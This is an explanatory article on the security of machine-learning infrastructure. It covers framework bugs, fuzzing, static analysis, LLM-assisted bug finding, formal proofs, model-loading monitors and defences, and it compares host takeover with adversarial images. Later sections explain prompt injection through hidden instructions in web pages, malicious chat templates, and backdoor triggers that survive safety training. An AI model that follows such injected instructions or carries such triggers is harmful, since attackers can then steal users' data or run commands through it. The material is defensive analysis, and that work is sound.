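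GPUs are another shared component. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the attackers breached both containers and a hypervisor and installed malware. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud has not confirmed any data theft. It has also not named the flaws, so it is unclear how the attackers got from the containers to the hypervisor.

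Customers with separate hardware don't share a kernel, hypervisor or GPU, but this separation offers little protection if the machines accept the same credentials. The intruder at Hugging Face needed to take over only one node to collect credentials for others.

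## Finding the bugs first and containing those that remain

Isolation limits what an attacker can do with a bug. Developers can also look for bugs before attackers do, using automatic tests, programs that inspect source code, language models and mathematical proofs. None of these methods would have found every kind of flaw in the earlier cases.

### What developers were fixing before 2023

For *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Lai, Chen and colleagues searched the code changes of TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe for words such as "crash" and "overflow". Two researchers then read the results and sorted 3,049 vulnerabilities into seven categories by root cause.

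Poor control of resources such as memory and tensors accounted for 950 of them (31%). This group includes missing checks on a tensor's shape and use of memory the program has already released. Another 418 came from wrong calculations, such as integer overflows and divisions by zero, and 112 from mistakes in parallel code. The paper gives no counts for the other four causes: missing protection, unhandled special cases, unchecked input or output, and poor coding practice.

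TensorFlow accounts for 71% of the total, partly because it was the only one of the five projects with its own security advisories. Only 443 of the vulnerabilities had a CVE, so many of the rest may be ordinary bugs that no attacker could use. The data end in January 2023, before anyone had reported the inference server flaws described earlier.

### Why fuzzing suits parsers better than models

Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL search for inputs that make a program run new code. They work well on file parsers because the bytes in a file determine which code the parser runs.

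If a parser checks four bytes in turn and stops at the first wrong one, a random guess at all four has a one in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) chance of passing. A fuzzer can detect when it has passed the first check because the parser then runs new code. The fuzzer keeps that byte and works on the next, so it needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts if it always changes the right byte.

A fuzzer that changes the pixels in a model's input image reaches hardly any new code after the first image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a photograph of a cat and a square of random dots go through the same operations in the same order if they are the same size. A wrong answer also doesn't crash the program, so Stevens and colleagues had to add a deliberate crash to OpenCV's face detector.

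Fuzzers for frameworks generate short programs that call the framework's functions with unusual tensor shapes and number types. Some compare the results from different processors or software, since a disagreement suggests a bug. But Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rise From The Ashes* that such a program still has to reach the faulty code and cause a visible failure, which may require a large model or particular hardware.

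### Five static analysers and 410 known bugs

Static analysers inspect source code without running it. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested five of them at York University in Canada. They collected 410 code changes that fixed known vulnerabilities: 245 in TensorFlow, 60 in MXNet, 58 in PyTorch and 47 in Mlpack. They ran the tools on the unfixed version of the files, then checked by hand whether any warning described the vulnerability.

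| Tool | Method | Warnings | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | Searches for the names of risky functions | 68 | 4.95% |
| RATS | Searches for the names of risky functions | 168 | 3.07% |
| Cppcheck | Looks for risky code structures | 10 | 0% |
| Infer | Tracks values from one function to another | 6 | 0% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Follows possible routes through the code | 270 | 0% |

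Even these low rates may be too high. The paper's abstract reports five detected vulnerabilities, another passage reports four, and a detailed list names six files. These totals are between 1.0% and 1.5% of 410.

At least one of the detections looks like a coincidence. TensorFlow's developers had fixed a possible overflow by raising a thread's memory allowance from 2 to 8 megabytes. Flawfinder flagged the line because it contained a function that joins pieces of text.

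An earlier study of ordinary C programs, which the York team cites, found that static analysers detected between 20% and 53% of vulnerabilities. Machine learning libraries are harder to analyse, partly because the mistake is often a missing check on a tensor passed in from Python. In one TensorFlow example, the code did not check that a tensor had at least three dimensions and could read the wrong memory if it had fewer. The faulty line calls no function that is risky in itself, so to detect the bug, a tool has to recognise the tensor and track whether any earlier code has checked its dimensions.

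The York team used "vulnerability" to mean any software defect, including logical and performance problems. The test therefore measures how well the tools find bugs in general, and only some of those bugs would help an attacker.

### Static analysis with a language model

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues described PHOENIX, which uses a language model to look for the kind of missing check that the older tools overlook. They tested it only on PyTorch. It works in four steps:

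1. The language model summarises 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 entries from a public list of common software weaknesses.
2. For each summary, it chooses the name of a related function or class, and a search tool retrieves the matching code from PyTorch.
3. The model records how a tensor's properties, such as its shape and number type, pass from Python to C++ or GPU code.
4. It then looks for places where the receiving code relies on a condition that no earlier code has checked.

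The search in the second step matters because language models can invent plausible code. When the researchers left out the search, the share of false alarms rose from 14% to 60%.

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 | 5 (14%) |
| Bandit | 172 | 1 | 171 (99%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 218 | 0 | 218 (100%) |

PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs PHOENIX found and accepted fixes for 20. Two fuzzers that also used a language model found 20 bugs between them, only one of which PHOENIX had found. Developers who used only PHOENIX or only the fuzzers would therefore have missed many of the 50 bugs the three tools found.

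These results aren't directly comparable with the York study's, because Shiri Harzevili and colleagues measured how many known bugs each tool found, whereas PHOENIX looked for new ones. Nobody knows how many bugs PyTorch contains, so the 31 could be a large or small share of the total.

Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the bugs have security consequences. One of their examples made PyTorch calculate part of a model's training incorrectly without crashing, which wouldn't give anyone control of the host. Another could be more serious. PyTorch was meant to calculate the number of communication channels that fit in a block of memory by dividing the block's size by four bytes times the number of processes. Someone had left out a pair of brackets. With a 1,024-byte block and eight processes, the correct and incorrect results are

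1,024 ÷ (4 × 8) = 32

1,024 ÷ 4 × 8 = 2,048

The check would accept channel numbers far beyond the real limit, so the program could access memory outside the block. An attacker would still need a way to choose the channel number, which the paper doesn't demonstrate.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's language models flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity, but its staff and outside firms had checked only some of them.

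Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes that finding flaws is now easy to do in parallel, while checking, ranking and fixing them takes longer. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the models, but the unanswered reports about SGLang's message sockets support this conclusion, since more reports would not have helped the maintainers fix those flaws.

### What a proof of memory safety covers

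Testing can't cover every input. Stevens and colleagues tried about 10 million changes to one photograph, but even a 1,024-byte file has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. A mathematical proof can cover all of those versions.

In OpenCV's palette bug, a header that declared *n* colours made the reader copy 4*n* bytes into a 1,024-byte space. Nobody could prove that the copy always fits, because it overflows when *n* is above 256. If the reader first rejects any *n* above 256, then 4*n* can't exceed 1,024, which proves that the copy fits for every header the reader accepts.

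Real programs need far longer proofs, which until recently took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem. In that project, the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed input to some of its functions. The researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements about every possible input, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. A program called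 Rocq checks every step, so people don't have to read the proofs.

The attempt also revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains what the proofs guarantee. For any input under 64 megabytes, each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is a strong result, but it has several limits:

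- It covers only the functions that the test programs call. Other functions in the same library may still have memory bugs.
- The test programs do one thing at a time. vLLM's race condition, in which one request turned off a check that another needed, falls outside this kind of proof.
- The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. Most servers use other processors.

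The last limit may not hold for long. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the most common type of server processor.

A proof of memory safety would not have prevented the attacks on Ray. A stranger could take over the host by submitting a job, which Ray would run without any memory error. A malicious pickle file can also give an attacker control without a memory error, since Python is supposed to call the functions named in the file.

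A different proof could show that Ray never starts a job without a valid token. But someone would first have to decide that this is a requirement, and Anyscale spent years arguing that it wasn't. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only what is in the specification, and only for the chosen model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point follows from what a proof is.

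A written standard makes this easier. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. Keras has no equivalent standard listing the functions its files should be able to call.

The same problem affects automatic searches for logic bugs, which occur when software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways to find them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

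### Restricting what a model may do at each stage

Models are regular, which makes them hard to fuzz but easy to monitor. Most PyTorch models need nearly the same access to a computer, whereas a text editor and a web server need very different access. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues used this similarity to design MOAT, which compares a model's behaviour with a short list of expected actions.

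MOAT watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. It has a separate list of allowed actions for each framework and stage. A model may read its own file while loading, but it has no reason to read the user's password file or contact a server. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models that they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. Each of the five lists has four to 21 entries. Adding another framework would take an experienced analyst one or two working days.

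They tested their version on 31 attacks with the frameworks' own protections turned off:

| Source of the attack | Number of attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| TensorAbuse, which misuses TensorFlow's normal functions | 4 | 4 |
| Seven Keras flaws and one PyTorch flaw, all with CVEs | 23 | 23 |
| A Keras layer that loads an outside TensorFlow model | 4 | 4 |

The flaw in the last row was not public at the time. The researchers noticed it when MOAT recorded harmless models loading outside files. This is good evidence that the method can reveal flaws nobody has written a rule for.

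They also loaded 77,974 models from Hugging Face. MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check found that all 23 were malicious. With no false alarms among about 78,000 models, the false-alarm rate for similar models is probably below one in 26,000 (3 ÷ 78,000). However, the researchers excluded 10,815 other files that needed additional software, and those might have caused false alarms. They didn't check the unflagged models by hand, so the number of missed attacks is unknown.

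MOAT missed 21 models labelled malicious in the collection that Kellas and colleagues had used to test pickle scanners. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled those 21 as harmless, mostly because they only print a message, which reduced the number of misses to zero. The relabelling is reasonable, since Ali and Case had made a similar objection to the collection.

Starting MOAT took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on a laptop, and monitoring added at most about 3.2 seconds. Larger files took longer to load because reading them requires more system calls. During predictions, the model's size had little effect on the delay because multiplying numbers requires no system calls.

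The researchers' version of the monitor records forbidden actions but doesn't block them. If a malicious model steals a key, the operator finds out only afterwards, so the test should run on a machine with nothing worth stealing. An attacker could also write a model that does nothing harmful when it detects monitoring. The researchers knew of no such models, but attackers have had little reason to make them while few people use this kind of monitor.

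### Five defences applied to nine attacks

Operators can't wait for developers to find every bug. The next table compares five common defences:

- **Authentication:** the software requires a login or secret key for every function.
- **Private network:** strangers can't connect to the software.
- **Least privilege:** the software's account and credentials have only the rights it needs.
- **Sandboxing:** the software runs in its own virtual machine, which can't reach internal addresses.
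- **Fast patching:** the operator installs each fix within a few days of its release.

The entries are inferences from how each attack worked, not experimental results.

| Attack | Authentication | Private network | Least privilege | Sandboxing | Fast patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted image in Caffe | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limited | Limited | Stopped after the fix |
| PyTorch checkpoint, CVE-2025-32434 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limited | Limited | Stopped |
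| vLLM video | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Stopped |
| SGLang message broker | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| ShadowRay | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Unchanged |
| Ray through a browser | Stopped | Unchanged | Limited | Limited | Stopped |
| LiteLLM gateway | Unchanged | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Probably stopped |
| MLflow webhook | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
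| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limited | Stopped |

Authentication works best against attacks that only use normal functions, as with ShadowRay. It doesn't stop a malicious file that an authorised user opens. It also fails if the login itself has a flaw, which is probably how the attackers got into the LiteLLM gateway. vLLM's API key would have been weak protection because attackers could bypass it.

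A private network would have stopped five of the nine attacks, but customers need to be able to reach a company's chatbot. If the chatbot accepts videos, a proxy may pass a malicious one to vLLM. A firewall around the network also doesn't stop a developer's browser from reaching Ray inside it. Blocking outgoing connections as well would limit some attacks that arrive in files. For example, a malicious checkpoint could still run code, but it couldn't open a remote shell to the attacker's computer.

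Least privilege reduces the damage after a break-in. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the attacker could not have created a privileged container if the machine's identity had lacked permission to do so. LiteLLM is harder to protect this way because a gateway needs its provider keys to work, so an attacker who controls it can steal them. The NVIDIA flaw took effect on the host before the container had started, so restricting the container's account would have made no difference.

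Sandboxing would have kept MLflow from fetching credentials from the cloud metadata service. An attacker who used the NVIDIA flaw to escape from a container would have reached a virtual machine with no other customers on it. Sandboxing would have done less to stop cryptocurrency mining on Ray, since a miner needs only the processors the sandbox already provides.

A private network would have stopped five of the nine attacks, and fast patching would have stopped the other four, provided that fixes were available.

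Even a few days can be too long to wait before patching. The first recorded attempt to exploit the LMDeploy flaw came about 84 hours after the advisory appeared in LMDeploy's own repository, but only about 12 hours after it appeared in GitHub's main database. An operator who took three days to patch would have been in time only by acting on the repository's advisory.

Installing every release immediately is also risky because a release can be malicious, as happened with LiteLLM in October 2026. Operators who waited a day before updating avoided that version, but waiting a day after GitHub listed the LMDeploy flaw would have left a server exposed to the first attempt to exploit it.

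## How taking over the host differs from attacking the model's behaviour

Researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs, an experiment reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST. An attack like this doesn't need a software bug, so there is nothing to patch, and none of the five defences compared above would stop it.

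### Two images sent to one classifier

Suppose a website uses a model to label photographs that visitors upload. An attacker could upload an adversarial image, which the model mislabels, or a malformed image that exploits a bug in the image decoder, like the BMP file used to take over Caffe's sample program.

A very simple classifier shows how an adversarial image works. It multiplies each colour value in the picture by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "dog". If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

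ε × (|*w₁*| + |*w₂*| + … + |*wₙ*|)

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has *n* = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255 ≈ 5.9

Changes to an image that are too small for anyone to see could make a model label a cat as a dog. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, works out how each input value affects the model's error, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the error. The decoder and the framework work correctly throughout.

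The malformed image takes effect in the decoder, before the model runs.

| | Adversarial image | Image that exploits the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The model's answer for that image | What the program does next |
| What the attacker needs | The weights, answers to test queries or a similar model | A vulnerable decoder that accepts the file, and often a memory address |
| What the attacker gains | A wrong label | The rights of the process |
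| Whether it keeps working | Usually, until someone changes the model | Until someone fixes the decoder, though an intruder may already have installed other programs |
| How to detect it | Compare the label with the picture | Look for crashes, new programs and unusual connections |
| What repairs it | Retraining, which only reduces the problem | A corrected decoder, and a clean host if the attacker got in |

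An attacker who can't see the weights can still make an adversarial image by sending the model test pictures and studying its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model and prepare the image on that, because images that fool one model often fool others. Some attackers need neither method. Researchers studying a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages examined 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring pictures.

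Attackers can make a lot of money by getting a model to give a wrong label. ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, when fraudsters were trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

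An adversarial image is harder to detect than a takeover because the server's logs show an ordinary request and an ordinary answer. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images, and later work found that detecting them is as hard as making a model resist them. Even someone who notices the wrong label may not know the cause, since Xiao and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell deliberate manipulation from insufficient training.

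The two kinds of attack differ most in how they can be fixed. One comparison in OpenCV's code stops every oversized BMP palette. For adversarial images, the NIST report lists three promising approaches, each with a drawback. Adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data with their correct labels, usually makes the model less accurate on normal pictures. Randomized smoothing, which tests the model's answer under added noise, also reduces accuracy. Formal verification of a model's output takes a lot of computation. Many other defences have failed, including 13 that one team defeated in a single paper.

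### Prompt injection and a server exploit

Suppose a language model summarises web pages, and one page contains a hidden instruction to end every summary with the word "banana". The model receives its developer's instructions and the page through the same channel, so it may follow that instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database treats a visitor's text as commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models don't have separate channels for them.

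An exploit such as the vLLM video attack gives the attacker the rights of the server process, regardless of what the model is allowed to do. Prompt injection lets the attacker do only what the application allows the model to do. If the model only writes summaries, the attacker can make it write a misleading one. If it can read and send email, the attacker may be able to steal private messages without running any code on the host. If it can use a command line, the attacker may be able to run commands there even though every program is working as designed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes this last case in its entry on agents' tools.

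Prompt injection is also less predictable than most server exploits, since a model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. But an attacker can keep rewording the instruction, and some attack texts found on openly available models also work on closed ones. Updating vLLM doesn't help against prompt injection. The NIST report suggests treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the application so that a bad output can do little damage.

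### Whether software bugs are "strictly more powerful"

Stevens and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2017 paper that bugs in machine learning programs "enable strictly more powerful attacks" than the classic attacks on models. In the introduction, they say only that attacks exploiting these bugs "can be more powerful".

Taken literally, the stronger version means that an attacker with a bug can do everything an attacker without one can do, and something else as well. If *M* is the set of results available by manipulating the model and *S* is the set available through the bug, the claim is

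*M* ⊊ *S*

An attacker who fully controls the process that runs a model can do things that an adversarial image can't. They can return any label for any picture, including other people's. They can also copy the weights, replace them in memory and read users' data.

Stevens and colleagues had two further reasons: their altered photograph hid a face from OpenCV at the first attempt, and it required no knowledge of the model. Not needing to know the model is a real advantage, but "the first attempt" leaves out the millions of variations that the fuzzer had already tried on the researchers' own copy of OpenCV. Someone with a copy of a model can likewise prepare an adversarial image in advance.

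The other reason was that their attack on Malheur changed the stored data of reports that other people had supplied, which they considered new. However, data poisoning can also make a model give wrong answers on other people's inputs. It does this by changing what the model learns from its training data, without altering the inputs themselves.

The claim fails in several other cases:

- **The attacker can't reach a bug.** A camera on a car produces its own valid image files, so an attacker standing by the road has no way to send a malformed one. They can still put a sticker on a sign.
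- **The bug gives too little control.** Stevens and colleagues reported code execution for only two of their own seven bugs.
- **The process has few rights.** An attacker who takes over a decoder in a well-designed sandbox may be able to do less than one who injects a prompt into an assistant with access to a company's email.
- **The attack has to work on many systems.** A decoder exploit needs a particular range of software versions. An adversarial image may fool models that run on completely different software.

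Attacks on behaviour can also persist after the software is patched. If someone trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, it will still do so after its owner updates every library and moves it to a new computer. Researchers cited in the NIST report found that such hidden triggers can survive further training, including training meant to make the model safer.

A bug that gives an attacker control of the host is usually worse for the host's operator than an attack on the model's behaviour, but it cannot replace every attack on a model.

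### Attacks that fall into both groups

A software bug can change a model's answers without giving anyone control of the host. The memory bug in Malheur did this, and the overwrite that Xiao and colleagues described could do the same. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, found a case that didn't involve memory corruption.

The testing tool TensorScope gives the same inputs to functions that should do the same thing in different frameworks, then compares the results. It found 257 bugs in tests of 1,658 functions from six frameworks. Of these, 177 crashed the program and 80 caused inconsistent results or error handling.

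One of the bugs was in a converter that translates TensorFlow models into ONNX, a format that other software can run. The bug turned certain 8-bit whole numbers into 32-bit floating-point numbers, which shifted the results by about 0.01. The researchers converted MobileNet, a small image classifier, and tested it on 50,000 pictures. The model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.8%, and the conversion caused it to mislabel 1,741 pictures. For example, it correctly labelled one picture a snail with a confidence of 0.70 before the conversion, but labelled it a bubble with a confidence of 0.59 afterward.

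Nobody had altered the pictures or retrained the model. An attacker who knew about the bug could look for pictures that only the converted model gets wrong, but could not choose which wrong label it gave them. The attacker would also need a victim who had used that converter. Correcting the converter would fix the problem.

Bugs that produce wrong answers get little attention from security teams. All eight CVEs that Deng and colleagues received were for crashes or code execution. Stevens and colleagues had the same experience six years earlier.

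Attackers can also get into the host through a model's output if the serving program treats that output as code. vLLM did this with some tool calls, according to its maintainers' advisory for CVE-2025-9141, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026).

An attacker can use the chat template in a model file either to take over the host or to change the model's behaviour. A malicious template could run Python code on an SGLang server that rendered it without a sandbox. In July 2026, MITRE added an entry to ATLAS for templates that insert hidden instructions into every conversation without changing the model's weights. Jinja2's sandboxed mode blocks the Python code, but it would let the hidden instructions through because they are ordinary text.

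It is therefore more useful to classify these attacks by what would stop them than by what they achieve. If correcting a program's code would stop an attack, the attack exploits a software flaw, even if its only effect is to make the model output a wrong label.

### How NIST and MITRE classify the two risks

NIST makes a similar distinction. Its report covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, such as evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, but leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". Someone who used the report as a complete checklist would therefore miss most of the attacks described in earlier sections, including the vLLM video exploit and ShadowRay.

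NIST treats the two kinds of attack separately as a division of labour, but its report still describes software supply chain risks as critical and cites studies that recommend protecting data, models, software, networks and storage together. The two categories also overlap somewhat. The report mentions malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as a form of model poisoning, although a pickle file that runs a command doesn't depend on statistics.

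MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists both host takeover and attacks on a model's behaviour in its ATLAS knowledge base. It labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to and its maturity, on a scale from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized".

| Technique in ATLAS | Kind of system | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | Enterprise | Realized |
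| Evade AI Model | Predictive AI | Realized |
| LLM Prompt Injection | Generative and agentic AI | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Agentic AI | Demonstrated |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts | All of these | Realized |

The first entry covers any weakness in a program reachable from the internet. MITRE links it to the same technique in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and the "Enterprise" label marks it as a conventional attack. The last entry covers harmful model files. MITRE says such a file may exploit a software vulnerability but doesn't have to, so the entry includes both malicious pickles and malicious chat templates.

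According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI because traditional cybersecurity models, though essential, don't fully capture them. The separation is becoming less strict, as the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

### Who has to act

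The library's maintainers have to fix a decoder bug, and operators have to install the update. The people who trained the model can't help. Only someone who can retrain or replace the model can make it more resistant to adversarial images. A small company that runs a downloaded classifier can update OpenCV in an afternoon, but it may not have the data or computers to retrain the model.

The people who design an application also affect what prompt injection can do, because they decide whether the model can send email or only draft it, and whether a person has to approve a payment. A company that uses a model through a provider's website can't patch the provider's servers or change the model's weights, so these decisions are its main protection.

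Bugs that change a model's answers can easily become nobody's responsibility, because a security team may see no break-in and a machine learning team may assume the model made an ordinary mistake. Responsibility is even harder to assign when checking inputs slows the code. Stevens and colleagues asked whether OpenCV's designers should accept slower code to handle invalid files that application developers had failed to filter out. PyTorch's developers later faced a similar choice over the check on sparse tensors.

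### Why one test says little about the other

Tests of a classifier's resistance to adversarial images normally use valid images, and researchers often change the pixel values after the program has decoded the file. Such tests may therefore never give the decoder a malformed file. A classifier could resist every adversarial image in the test and still run on a host that an attacker can take over with a single malformed BMP file.

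Software tests can miss attacks on the model's behaviour, because an ordinary fuzzer does not check for wrong answers. Even a decoder mathematically proven to be memory-safe would pass an adversarial image to the model with the attacker's changes intact. A chatbot on a fully updated server with no known CVEs may still obey instructions hidden in a web page.

Security proofs for models are also much less advanced. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that widely used machine learning algorithms had no security proofs like those in modern cryptography, and that some theoretical results show limits on how well common defences can work.

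The results of a behaviour test may not apply when the same model runs on different software. Deng and colleagues' MobileNet lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy from conversion alone, so a company that tests its model in TensorFlow and then converts it should repeat the test on the version it puts online.
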